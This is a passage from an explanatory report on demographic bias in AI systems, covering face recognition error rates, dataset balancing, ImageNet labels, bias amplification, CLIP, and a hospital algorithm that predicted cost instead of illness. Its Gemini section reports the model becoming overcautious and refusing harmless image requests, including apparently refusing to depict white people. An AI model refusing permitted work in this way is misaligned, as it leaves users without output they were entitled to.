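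Real differences can be much larger. Grother reports results for an algorithm that Innovatrics submitted in 2023, with a single threshold used worldwide. When the algorithm compared different people of the same sex, age group and country of birth, it falsely matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35. The rate was about 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65.

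NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page on its Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, attributes false matches mainly to anatomically similar faces and notes that they occur even with perfect photographs. False match rates differ between groups when an algorithm gives systematically higher similarity scores to strangers in one group than to strangers in another. One possible cause is that the training data includes too few people from the group with higher scores. A network trained on few older Nigerian women may not learn to distinguish them well, and may therefore place their vectors close together.

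False matches are more likely when searching a database, because each search involves many comparisons. In an example from Grother, a database holds 20,000 people from a group with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 and 80,000 from a group with a rate of 1 in 10 million. The example assumes, for simplicity, that false matches occur only within a group. If none of the people searched for are in the database, a thousand searches for people from the smaller group would produce about 200 false matches, compared with about 8 for the larger group. Such errors can lead to wrongful arrests, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented cases in the United States as of March 2026.

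### Equal numbers of faces

If a shortage of training faces causes the differences, equal numbers should remove them. BUPT-BalancedFace, a training set built to provide equal numbers, has about 300,000 photographs of about 7,000 people from each of four groups, which its creators labelled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. Huber, Boutros and Damer (*Frequency Matters*, 2025) trained a network on the full set and then trained it again four times, leaving out one group each time. They tested it on Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), which has 6,000 pairs of photographs for each group, half of them showing the same person.

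| Training data | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Highest error rate divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four groups | 92.9% | 93.3% | 95.7% | 94.0% | 1.6 |
| No African faces | 80.3% | 92.3% | 94.9% | 93.2% | 3.9 |
| No Asian faces | 92.3% | 84.0% | 95.2% | 93.3% | 3.4 |
| No Caucasian faces | 91.9% | 92.8% | 90.9% | 93.1% | 1.3 |
| No Indian faces | 92.1% | 92.7% | 95.3% | 90.2% | 2.1 |

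Training on balanced data did not make accuracy equal across groups. With all four groups in the training set, the error rate was 7.1 percent for African faces and 4.3 percent for Caucasian faces. But leaving African faces out of the training set nearly tripled the error rate for them, to 19.8 percent.

The groups also depended to different degrees on having their own faces in the training data. Leaving out the Caucasian faces raised the error rate for Caucasian pairs by 4.8 points, while leaving out the African faces raised it for African pairs by 12.7 points. Training on the other three groups evidently helped more with Caucasian faces than with African ones. Ulster speakers of Irish were in a similar position to the African group, because recordings of other dialects helped them least and they still lagged behind when each dialect had equal hours of recordings.

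The network trained without Caucasian faces had the smallest differences in accuracy between groups of any network, but it was less accurate for every group than the network trained on the full set. Its fairness score was better because accuracy fell sharply for the group that had been ahead.

Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues had already challenged the case for equal numbers in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021). In their experiments, training only on African faces produced less bias than training on a balanced set, and mixes with extra African faces also gave more equitable results. This fits Huber and colleagues' figures. If training on other groups' photographs helps one group less, that group needs more than an equal share of its own. Researchers have to find out how much more by experiment, because they can't calculate it from the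 number of people in each group.

Accuracy figures like these also tend to overstate a matcher's performance. Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, point out that researchers usually pick the best threshold for each group separately, while a deployed system applies one threshold to everybody. They measure inequality at a single threshold with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if all groups have the same error rate and 1 if one group has all the errors. Four groups with false match rates of 1, 1, 1 and 5 in 100,000 would score 0.5.

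Linghu and colleagues trained the same network on the balanced set and on BUPT-GlobalFace, in which each group's share roughly matches its share of the world's population. They tested both versions on RFW and Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW).

| Inequality between groups | Balanced training, RFW | Unequal training, RFW | Balanced training, BFW | Unequal training, BFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False matches | 0.637 | 0.637 | 0.440 | 0.820 |
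| False non-matches | 0.135 | 0.064 | 0.198 | 0.135 |

The identical false match scores on RFW are weaker evidence against balancing than they seem. The scores that Linghu and colleagues report for this test all differ by about 0.06 or a multiple of it. This would happen if the threshold let through only 11 false matches among roughly 12,000 image pairs showing different people. If just one of those matches fell in a different group, the score could change by 0.06 or more. On BFW, where the scores vary more smoothly, balanced training nearly halved the inequality in false matches.

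The unequal training set gave more even results for false non-matches on both tests. It is larger, with 2 million photographs of 38,000 people compared with 1.3 million of 28,000, so its size may have made up for its imbalance. The two sets would have to be the same size to isolate the effect of balance.

### Which faces represent a group

Counting people by group treats everyone with the same label as interchangeable. To test that assumption, Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories*, trained a classifier to estimate how strongly each face belonged to each of the four groups. They then removed half the people in one group, keeping either the most typical 3,500, the least typical 3,500 or a random 3,500.

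Accuracy on African faces was 93.4 percent with the full training set. It fell to 92.8 percent when the most typical half remained, 91.9 percent with a random half and 90.0 percent with the least typical half. Accuracy could therefore differ by almost three points between two training sets with the same number of African faces. For Asian and Caucasian faces, however, the choice of half made almost no difference, so the finding is less general than Neto and colleagues suggest.

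They also built training sets by repeatedly removing a person from whichever group had the lowest average score. One version of the score added up the typicality of all of a person's photographs, which favoured people with many photographs. Removing 3,500 of the 28,000 people left average accuracy unchanged at 94.8 percent. The error rate fell from 6.6 to 6.0 percent for African faces and rose from 3.3 to 3.8 percent for Caucasian faces.

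Some of this may be chance. Removing 1,000 people at random also raised accuracy on African faces by 0.4 points, for no obvious reason. The comparison with removing the same number of people (3,500) at random is more persuasive, because that lowered average accuracy to 94.4 percent and left the error rate on African faces at 6.9 percent.

Neto and colleagues acknowledge that a high score only means that the classifier can easily assign a face to a group. Some low-scoring faces were mislabeled, and others could have belonged to more than one group. Accuracy averaged over four groups does not show how well training on the reduced dataset works for people of mixed ancestry, whose photographs may be among the first removed.

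### Lighting, hair and fine detail

Some differences in error rates come from the photographs submitted for matching, and changing the training set won't improve those photographs. NIST mentions underexposed pictures of dark-skinned people, overexposed pictures of fair-skinned people, and cameras that nobody adjusts for very tall or short people. These problems mainly cause false non-matches.

In *Lights, Camera, Matching*, Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025) studied how lighting affects similarity scores for mugshots of white and African American women. They looked only at pairs showing the same woman, for which a higher score is better. The white women had lower scores, the reverse of what most discussions of racial bias suggest. Overexposure, which hides detail, was a likely reason. Among white women's photographs with a single peak in their brightness values, 40 percent had nearly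 white pixels over at least a quarter of the facial skin.

The researchers then selected equal numbers of pairs with similar lighting from each group. When the two photographs in each pair had almost the same median brightness, the distance between the groups' scores fell by up to 46.8 percent. When the photographs had a more varied range of brightness, it fell by up to 57.6 percent, and both groups' average scores rose.

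The photographs in this test were selected because they were favourable, so the result shows how much lighting contributes but not how to correct a bad picture. It also does not cover false matches. In earlier work, the same team found that photographs of two different people were more likely to be falsely matched when both were underexposed or both were overexposed. An agency that controls its own cameras can act on these findings without retraining a model.

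Huber and colleagues cite studies that also link the accuracy gap between men and women to hairstyle, facial hair and make-up. Hair that covers part of the face, for instance, leaves fewer pixels to compare. One experiment they cite found that balancing the training data by gender did not necessarily reduce the gap, which makes sense if the women's test photographs show less of the face.

Huber and colleagues looked for a cause of bias that people cannot see. They split photographs into bands of detail, from broad patches of light and shade to fine texture, then removed one band at a time and measured how much the networks' similarity scores changed. In most of their networks, broad shading mattered more for African faces than for the other groups, and fine texture mattered more for Asian faces. These differences usually grew when they left a group out of training. This links reliance on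 particular bands to bias but does not establish which causes the other. Huber and colleagues also leave open whether evening out the bands would make a matcher fairer.

### Training on the closest strangers

Since false matches come from the few most similar strangers, Linghu and colleagues developed DeSCon, which changes the training objective to concentrate on them. ArcFace compares each photograph with the central vectors, but a matcher in use compares photographs with each other. DeSCon therefore adds a second term to the loss that compares photographs directly. In DeSCon-Hard, this term takes the ten photographs of other people in the same group that are most similar to a given photograph and makes them less similar to it. If the groups in the training set are unequal, DeSCon also reweights the loss so that every group counts equally.

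The table compares it with ordinary ArcFace training and an earlier method, MixFairFace, all on the balanced training set. The true match rate is the share of same-person pairs that the matcher accepts. VGGFace2 is a test set with unequal groups.

| Network and method | True match rate, RFW | False match inequality, RFW | BFW | VGGFace2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, ArcFace | 74.1% | 0.637 | 0.440 | 0.789 |
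| Smaller, MixFairFace | 77.2% | 0.758 | 0.545 | 0.831 |
| Smaller, DeSCon-Hard | 74.7% | 0.577 | 0.418 | 0.767 |
| Larger, ArcFace | 75.4% | 0.879 | 0.641 | 0.865 |
| Larger, MixFairFace | 75.6% | 0.577 | 0.503 | 0.886 |
| Larger, DeSCon-Hard | 75.8% | 0.637 | 0.344 | 0.798 |

DeSCon-Hard reduced inequality in all six comparisons with ArcFace without lowering the true match rate on RFW, and it added less than one percent to the training time. Most of the reductions were modest, and the one for the smaller network on RFW could come from a single false match. The largest improvement on BFW lowered the inequality score to 0.344, about the score if one group had three times the false match rate of each of the other three. The method needs group labels only during training.

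MixFairFace narrowed differences in false non-matches more in most of the tests. But on IJB-C, a large general benchmark, the smaller network was much less accurate overall with MixFairFace, with a true match rate of 73.4 percent compared with 90.9 percent with ArcFace.

When both networks used ArcFace, the larger one had more unequal false match rates than the smaller one on all three tests. But its accuracy, measured with a separate threshold for each group, varied less between groups, with a standard deviation of 0.67 compared with 0.93 for the smaller network. A developer who relied on this usual measure would have wrongly concluded that the larger network was fairer in use.

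Developers can also adjust the scores after training. One such method, score normalisation, compares each face with a set of reference faces and corrects for groups whose similarity scores tend to be high. On RFW, it matched DeSCon-Hard's false match inequality for the smaller network. But it requires extra comparisons with every use, and the version that corrects by group also requires each person's group to be known or guessed.

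### What NIST's tests show in 2026

NIST tests algorithms that companies submit, using photographs that the developers never see. Accuracy has risen greatly. In one of Grother's examples, two algorithms from 2014 failed to match two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 gave the same pair a similarity score that fewer than one in two million pairs of photographs of different people would reach. Given a photograph of Grother in full profile, recent algorithms also found a portrait of him taken ten years earlier, in 2004, among photographs of 12 million other people.

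Differences between groups have continued alongside this progress. NIST's 2019 study of demographic effects, which used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, found higher false match rates for women, for East Asian and African people, and for the old and very young, with large variations between algorithms. According to Grother, NIST's tests since then have found that false match rates depend on demographics for most of the algorithms submitted. In August 2026, Singal reported that the leading companies' accuracy in database searches was converging (*NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*). A month later, Singal reported new leaders in one-to-one matching but continuing differences between groups (*NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*).

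False match rates can be just as uneven across groups in searches as in one-to-one comparisons. In an example Grother gives, a threshold meant to produce false matches in 1 of every 500 searches for eastern European women produced them in 1 of every 16 searches for East Asian women.

A more accurate algorithm is sometimes fairer too. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) notes that, in the 2019 study, the search algorithms with the most equal false match rates were also among the most accurate. But Grother describes a highly accurate algorithm, submitted by the Chinese company CloudWalk in December 2020, whose false match rates still varied widely by country, age and sex. Some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, as one would expect if their developers trained them on many such faces.

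Among named products, Idemia-009, from the French company Idemia, has a documented claim to the smallest differences between groups. Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms in latest NIST* reported the company's announcement that the algorithm had nearly identical false match rates across groups in NIST's September 2022 results and ranked as the fairest of the 100 most accurate. This is the company's own interpretation of a four-year-old test, and newer algorithms have since changed the rankings.

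Which algorithm is fairest also depends on the measure used. NIST divides people into 50 groups by region, age and sex, and publishes several measures, including the Gini coefficient and the ratio of the highest false match rate to the lowest. Suppose one algorithm has false match rates of 1, 1, 1 and 10 in a million for four groups, and another has 1, 10, 10 and 10. The ratio is 10 for both, but the Gini coefficient is 0.69 for the first and 0.29 for the second. By that measure the second looks much fairer, even though it serves three groups badly instead of one. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) describes research by the testing company Fime and academic partners, which likewise found that no single measure can reliably assess demographic bias.

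## Image classifiers and generators: categories, context and default depictions

Adding photographs of a group helps only if their labels are right. In face matching, the label is a person's identity, which is a matter of fact. Many other image classifiers have learned from labels for types of people, and some of these labels, such as "snob", can't be verified from a photograph.

### Labels that a photograph cannot support

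Many vision networks train first on ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs. Its makers took their categories, which included "snob", from WordNet, a database of English words begun in the 1980s. They searched the web for pictures of each noun and paid online workers to confirm which ones fitted. In September 2019, Crawford and Paglen's *Excavating AI* described how pictures of people had been labelled. A child in sunglasses was labelled "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person", and a young woman on a beach towel was labelled "kleptomaniac". Assistant professors and associate professors had separate categories, although academic rank isn't visible in a person's face.

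Some of these labels are insults, which a developer can find and delete. "Debtor" is milder, but a photograph doesn't show whether someone owes money. A network trained on that category learns whatever its pictures happen to have in common, perhaps shabby clothes. More balanced data, such as an equal share of debtors from every ethnic group, wouldn't correct this because the pictures still wouldn't show who is in debt.

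A team that included ImageNet's co-creator Fei-Fei Li was already reviewing the dataset's 2,832 categories of people. According to the team's paper, *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), twelve graduate students marked 1,593 of the categories as offensive or sensitive. Online workers then rated, from 1 to 5, how easily each of the other 1,239 brought a picture to mind. "Rock star" scored 4.86 and "hobbyist" 1.20. Only 158 categories scored 4 or more, and the team recommended training on those alone.

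A high rating does not guarantee that a category can be recognised by sight. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5, probably because many people can picture their own, although nothing visible separates daughters from other women and girls. High accuracy does not guarantee this either. A network trained by Yang and colleagues recognised 89 percent of the pictures for "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, because many of the pictures showed ancient artefacts.

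The remaining categories were still unbalanced. On average, 6.2 percent of a category's pictures showed people with dark skin, but for "rapper" the figure was 66.4 percent. Yang and colleagues proposed a web tool that would remove pictures of overrepresented groups until a category reached a mix chosen by the user. A developer who wanted similar error rates for men and women could choose equal numbers of each, while one who wanted the data to resemble the population could use census figures. The tool would balance only one attribute at a time, since balancing both gender and skin colour would leave too few pictures.

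Crawford and Paglen welcomed the removals as a first step but doubted that "technical de-biasing" would resolve the deeper issues, according to The Art Newspaper (2019). They argue in their essay that nobody can build training data from a neutral standpoint, and that deleting offensive words or equalising skin tones will not easily fix the problem. The objection is strong for "debtor" and "daughter" but weaker for "trumpeter", another ImageNet category, since people can usually agree on whether someone in a photograph is playing a trumpet.

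The cleaned dataset came out in 2021 and has had little effect on the models people use. *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) surveyed 65 models from a popular software library that were trained on some version of the full collection. Only one used the cleaned version, although 20 came out after it. The cleaned version also kept 25,593 pictures from deleted categories because they had a second label. Some pictures once filed under "lover" are now under "bosom". The smaller set of 1,000 categories that most developers use did not change, according to ImageNet (2021), and only three of those categories describe people.

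### How a model exaggerates who cooks

A model can also learn a stereotype from accurate labels. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, studied imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with an activity and the person doing it. Men were the cooks in 33 percent of the training pictures of cooking, but the trained model named a man as the cook in only 16 percent of new cooking pictures from the same source.

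To measure this effect, Zhao and colleagues calculate each gender's share of an activity:

share of women = pictures with a woman / (pictures with a woman + pictures with a man)

*Bias amplification* is the share of the training data's majority gender in the model's predictions minus its share in the training data. For women and cooking, it is 0.84 − 0.67 = 0.17. It averaged 0.05 across all imSitu activities and 0.036 across everyday objects in COCO, another photo collection. It was larger for activities that were already lopsided. For example, men made up 88 percent of the people tuning something in the training data and 100 percent in the predictions.

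Ordinary training can produce this result without any error in the data, because a model that always picks the most likely answer will nearly always choose the majority category when the evidence is weak. Suppose the model can tell the cook's gender in half of the pictures, while in the other half the person is blurred or turned away. Two-thirds of cooks are women, so "woman" is the best guess for every unclear picture. The model then identifies men only in the clear half, and labels 16.5 percent of all the cooks as men (0.5 × 33 percent).

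Zhao and colleagues corrected the predictions without retraining the model. Their method adjusts the model's scores across a batch of pictures to try to bring each activity's gender ratio within five points of the training data's. On imSitu's test pictures, it cut average bias amplification by 40.5 percent, while accuracy fell only from 24.14 to 24.01 percent. The share of cooks labeled as men rose only from 16 to 20 percent. Even if the method matched the training data's ratio exactly, men would still be only a third of the cooks.

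### Why balanced data still carried gender

An obvious next step is to balance the training data so that each label has as many men as women. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* with models that recognised objects or activities. These models did not predict gender, so the researchers needed a different measure of bias, which they call leakage.

Wang and colleagues trained a second classifier to guess the gender of the person in a picture from a list of labels alone. If plates appear more often with women, the label "plate" is a clue. With equal numbers of men and women, random guesses would be right half the time, so accuracy above 50 percent means that the labels reveal gender. Leakage is the accuracy of the classifier's guesses, and they measured it once with the true labels and once with the model's output. Because the model's mistakes make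 gender harder to guess, they also added random errors to the true labels until these were no more accurate than the model. Amplification is the model's leakage minus the leakage of the altered labels.

| How often the second classifier guessed gender correctly | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the true labels | 67.72% | 53.15% | 68.26% | 53.99% |
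| From true labels with random errors | 60.53% | 52.85% | 56.46% | 53.20% |
| From the model's output | 70.46% | 63.22% | 76.93% | 74.83% |
| Amplification, in points | 9.93 | 10.37 | 20.47 | 21.63 |

Balancing removed nearly all the clues to gender from the labels, but the models' outputs still revealed it. Wang and colleagues attribute this to unlabelled things in the pictures. For example, a dataset might have equal numbers of men and women cooking, with children in many of the kitchen scenes. If "child" is not one of the labels, nobody will have balanced it. A network can learn that a child in the picture makes cooking more likely. If children appear more often with women across the whole dataset, the network will then overpredict cooking for women. COCO has labels for only 80 kinds of object, and its photographs contain many others.

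The word "amplification" slightly overstates the result. On COCO, balancing reduced how often the second classifier could guess gender from the model's output, from 70 to 63 percent. That classifier also read the model's detailed numerical scores but only yes-or-no versions of the true labels, so some of the difference between the two may come from the richer format. Balancing also cut COCO from 22,826 training pictures to 6,156, which made the model much less accurate. None of this explains why gender was still so easy to guess on imSitu, where the balanced set kept 60 percent of the pictures.

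Hiding people's faces barely helped, reducing amplification on COCO from 9.9 to 9.3 points. Changing the training objective worked better. In *adversarial training*, a second network tries to guess gender from the main network's internal features, and the main network has to recognise the objects while making those guesses fail:

loss = recognition error − λ × the second network's error

A larger λ puts more emphasis on hiding gender. Hiding gender cut bias amplification to 4.6 points on COCO and from 20.5 to 6.6 on imSitu. Accuracy, measured by the F1 score (which accounts for both false alarms and misses), fell by 1.2 points on COCO and 2.3 on imSitu. The method can suppress a clue such as the presence of children even if no one has labeled children in the images, but it needs gender labels during training.

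### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

Google chose a much blunter remedy for its best-known image recognition failure. In 2015, soon after the company released Google Photos, the Black software developer Jacky Alciné found that the app had labelled pictures of him and a friend "gorillas". Google apologised and stopped the app from using the label. According to Business2Community, Google engineer Yonatan Zunger said the company was also working on longer-term fixes, such as better recognition of dark-skinned faces.

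The block stayed in place for years. WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) reported that gorillas and some other primates were still missing from the app's vocabulary. The *New York Times* tested the app again in 2023, in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, and found that it still could not find gorillas after eight years. Neither could Apple's photo app. An undated page, Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS*, describes the block as still in place "nearly a decade later".

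Blocking a word doesn't change the network, which still turns each photograph into features and scores before a filter discards one of the possible answers. Retraining would change the scores, and testers could check the result by counting mistakes on photographs of Black people and of gorillas. Google may well have improved the network since 2015, but people outside the company can't use the app to find out while the filter is on.

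There is a reasonable case for keeping the filter anyway. Even if retraining made this mistake as rare as one in ten million photographs of Black people, the network would still produce a hundred insulting labels in a billion such photographs. A filter can block one particular word completely, with little inconvenience to someone looking for zoo pictures. But it doesn't prevent insulting labels that nobody has thought to block, or other mistakes the network makes with dark-skinned people.

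### Balancing a billion captioned pictures

Newer image models have no fixed list of labels to block or balance. CLIP, a widely copied design, uses one network to turn pictures into vectors and another to do the same for captions. Training moves each picture's vector toward that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. A user can then classify a picture by comparing it with any phrase, such as "a nurse".

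*CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, is the largest study of balancing such data. The researchers trained more than 150 models, most of them on a billion pairs of pictures and captions from the web. Their program drops about 10 percent of the pairs so that men and women appear equally often and gender no longer correlates with any occupation on a list.

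They measured two kinds of bias. *Representation bias* is a tendency to favour "man" or "woman" for pictures that give no evidence of either. *Association bias* is the difference between how strongly a model links an occupation with men and with women:

association bias = | average score for "nurse" on pictures of men − average score on pictures of women |

Balancing the training data reduced both representation bias and association bias, but its timing affected them differently. Representation bias depended largely on the last data a model was trained on, even if that was only the final 10 percent of training, so a short fine-tuning run on balanced data was enough to reduce it. Association bias fell gradually with the total time spent training on balanced data, whether early or late. A short fine-tuning run at the end is therefore not enough to weaken the link between nurses and women, and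 Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recommend balancing the data from the start.

Even then, much of the association remained. In one test, a model saw a picture of a man and a picture of a woman and had to choose which person had a given job. For the most stereotyped job in one set of faces, the model chose one gender about 69 percent of the time without balancing and about 65 percent with it, so the gap between genders fell from 38.8 points to 29.9. On two other sets of pictures, the gap fell from 38.2 to 33.7 and from 28.4 to 20.5.

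One likely reason is, again, unlabelled cues. A model may connect pilots with men because cockpits look like machinery, and machinery appears with men elsewhere in the data. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues asked a language model to suggest such cues, including "computer" and "briefcase", and balanced those too. This reduced representation bias further but made the association between gender and occupation worse than balancing occupations alone did. They think the extra requirements conflicted with the original ones, since no selection of pairs could satisfy them all.

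Balancing removed more pictures with people than without, so the models got better at classifying objects but worse at matching captions to everyday scenes. When the researchers filtered out badly matched captions and used a newer training method, the balanced model did better at both. Its accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.0 to 77.5 percent, and its top five choices included a correct caption 87.1 percent of the time, up from 86.0.

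These results are more encouraging for balancing than Wang and colleagues' results, and the scale of the data may help explain why. A model trained on a billion pairs only once or twice has little chance to memorise them, so the correction is less likely to fade during training.

### What a chief executive should look like

Unlike a classifier, which labels an existing picture, a generator produces pictures from a written request and has to supply any details the request leaves out. When Alabdulmohsin and colleagues asked Google's Imagen for clip art of a manager talking to a secretary, they specified only the characters' jobs and the colours of their clothes. Imagen drew the managers as men and the secretaries as women.

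Someone who asks an image generator for "a chief executive" leaves the person's gender, race and age open, so no single picture can be wrong about them. Bias appears only over many pictures, as a difference between the mix of people the generator produces and the mix it ought to produce. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues do not specify the target mix in their definition because, they say, the right mix depends on the context.

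A picture editor who wants to show business as it is might prefer a generator that matches current statistics. Training on web pictures doesn't guarantee this, because image searches exaggerate the gender ratios of occupations, according to research cited by Yang and colleagues. A generator that favours the most likely picture would exaggerate them further, as the cooking model did. Even a generator that matched the real proportions exactly would look biased to most users. If one chief executive in ten is a woman, a set of four pictures will contain no women 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴).

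**Equal shares.** If men and women were equally likely to appear, only 6 percent of such sets would be all male. This avoids teaching viewers that executives are men, but it misrepresents who executives are today. For race, someone must also decide which groups to equalise. *D3G* (Hickmon, 2025), a study of image classification, sorts people into either four racial groups or seven. Equal shares would make a quarter of the executives white with four groups and a seventh with seven.

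An image generator could base its default depictions on the user's country. A user in Nairobi might reasonably expect mostly Kenyan faces, and matching local statistics would produce them. But if few women run companies there, few would appear in pictures of company heads. The user may also be illustrating an article about Germany, in which case Kenyan statistics would be the wrong guide. Google instead wanted its Gemini chatbot to reflect the diversity of its users around the world, according to Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation*.

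Google introduced a feature for generating images of people in Gemini in early February 2024 and paused it within three weeks. MobileSyrup reported that Gemini produced a racially diverse group when asked for German soldiers of the Nazi era, and added non-white figures to pictures of America's Founding Fathers. Gizmodo (2024) also described Black Vikings and an apparent refusal to generate images of white people. Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan apologised on 23 February in a post titled *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*.

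Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* quotes the two causes Raghavan gave. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become "way more cautious" than intended and refused harmless requests. He said that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any particular group, and that someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get one.

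Google applied a diversity target meant for open-ended requests to requests that already determined who should appear. People disagree about what mix of chief executives an image generator should show, but not about who served in the German army in 1943 or what skin colour a user has specified for a veterinarian. Both a correction and any test of it have to distinguish these cases. A test that measured only the variety of faces would have rated Gemini's images of racially diverse Nazi soldiers above historically accurate ones.

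## Wrong targets and conflicting definitions of fairness

A model can pass every accuracy test and still be wrong about people if its developers trained and tested it on the wrong outcome. The best-documented case is the hospital algorithm that Mullainathan contrasted with biased employers. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) could document it so well in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* because, unlike most outsiders, they could see the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the outcome it predicted and the patients' medical records.

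### A hospital algorithm that predicted cost

American hospitals and insurers use the algorithm to choose patients for care-management programmes, which offer people with complex illnesses extra nursing and more appointments. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile, and prompted doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict a patient's total cost in the following year. Its inputs did not include race.

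The study compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Black patients with a median score later cost $5,147, and white patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, childcare, distrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a target, since hospitals measure it reliably.

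To test how much the target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same patients and inputs, changing only the outcome each one predicted. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each model ranked highest.

| Outcome the model predicted | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
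| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group. A hospital that only wanted to find its most expensive patients would still prefer predicting cost, so the choice of target depends on what the programme is for.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis in its own data on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the inputs and training process but replaced cost as the target with an index that combined cost and health. This cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions. The technical fix was ordinary, and it worked because someone had questioned the use of cost as the target.

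The study's better-known figures, 17.7 and 46.5 percent, come from a simulation. The researchers started with the patients above the 97th percentile, 17.7 percent of whom were Black. They then replaced healthier white patients in this group with sicker Black patients from below the threshold until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share to 46.5 percent. The increase measures how far the original scores were from treating equally ill patients equally, and none of the retrained models came close to a 46.5 percent share.

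Doctors helped decide who joined the programme but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3 percent, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have made it 29.2 percent.

### Why more records would not have helped

The $1,801 shortfall doesn't cancel out over many patients, as random typing errors mostly would, because it runs in the same direction for one group. Training on ten times as many insurance claims would only have made the model learn the shortfall more precisely. Giving Black patients more weight in training would have made the model fit their costs better, but those costs understated their illness.

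Giving a model more information about each person can even make matters worse, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) proved in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*. For example, two people may each have three past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. The same policing also makes a future arrest more likely. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on crime, a model that predicts arrests and includes the neighbourhood will therefore give that person the higher score, even though they are less likely to commit a crime.

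Their rule is to leave out an input if, among otherwise similar people, it rises with the recorded outcome and falls with the true one, or the reverse. They tested the idea on a synthetic version of the hospital data, using two models that predicted cost. One had 150 inputs, and the other had 128, without past costs, age, sex or race. Whatever the size of the programme, the model with fewer inputs selected more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and more Black patients.

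A hospital with no better target could use this method to reduce the harm. But it cannot tell from cost data which inputs to drop, because the rule for dropping them depends on the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring that outcome for a small sample of people, which may be affordable even when measuring it for everyone is not. A sample can also help the hospital choose a target. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method that compared the three possible targets in the hospital case using 1,024 patient records, about 3 percent of those available.

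### Removing the group column

Excluding race from the model's inputs did not protect Black patients, and adding it would probably have changed little. Black and white patients with the same score later had about the same costs, so the other inputs already contained nearly all the information about spending that race could have added.

Columns that carry information about a group are called proxies. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a home address, which often predicts race fairly accurately. Several weak proxies can also predict someone's group accurately when combined. Suppose two groups are the same size, and five unrelated characteristics are each twice as common in group A as in group B. Someone with all five is 32 times (2⁵) as likely to come from group A as from group B, a probability of 97 percent. This is why Kamiran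 and Calders' decision tree favoured men just as much after they deleted the sex column.

A developer could also delete the proxies, but there may be little left to predict with. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) uses the example of parole. A judge would obviously consider the number of previous offences, but that number can also reflect biased policing. Kusner and Loftus write that most data have some such history, so researchers may have to choose between removing all of the data and keeping biased data.

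Including the group column doesn't fix a biased target either. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that used age, body mass index and race to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed a patient with diabetes. Many people have diabetes without knowing it. When cases found by blood tests were also counted, the model's scores were too low for every group, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. A clinic that used the scores to decide whom to test would miss many of the undiagnosed cases.

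### The COMPAS dispute

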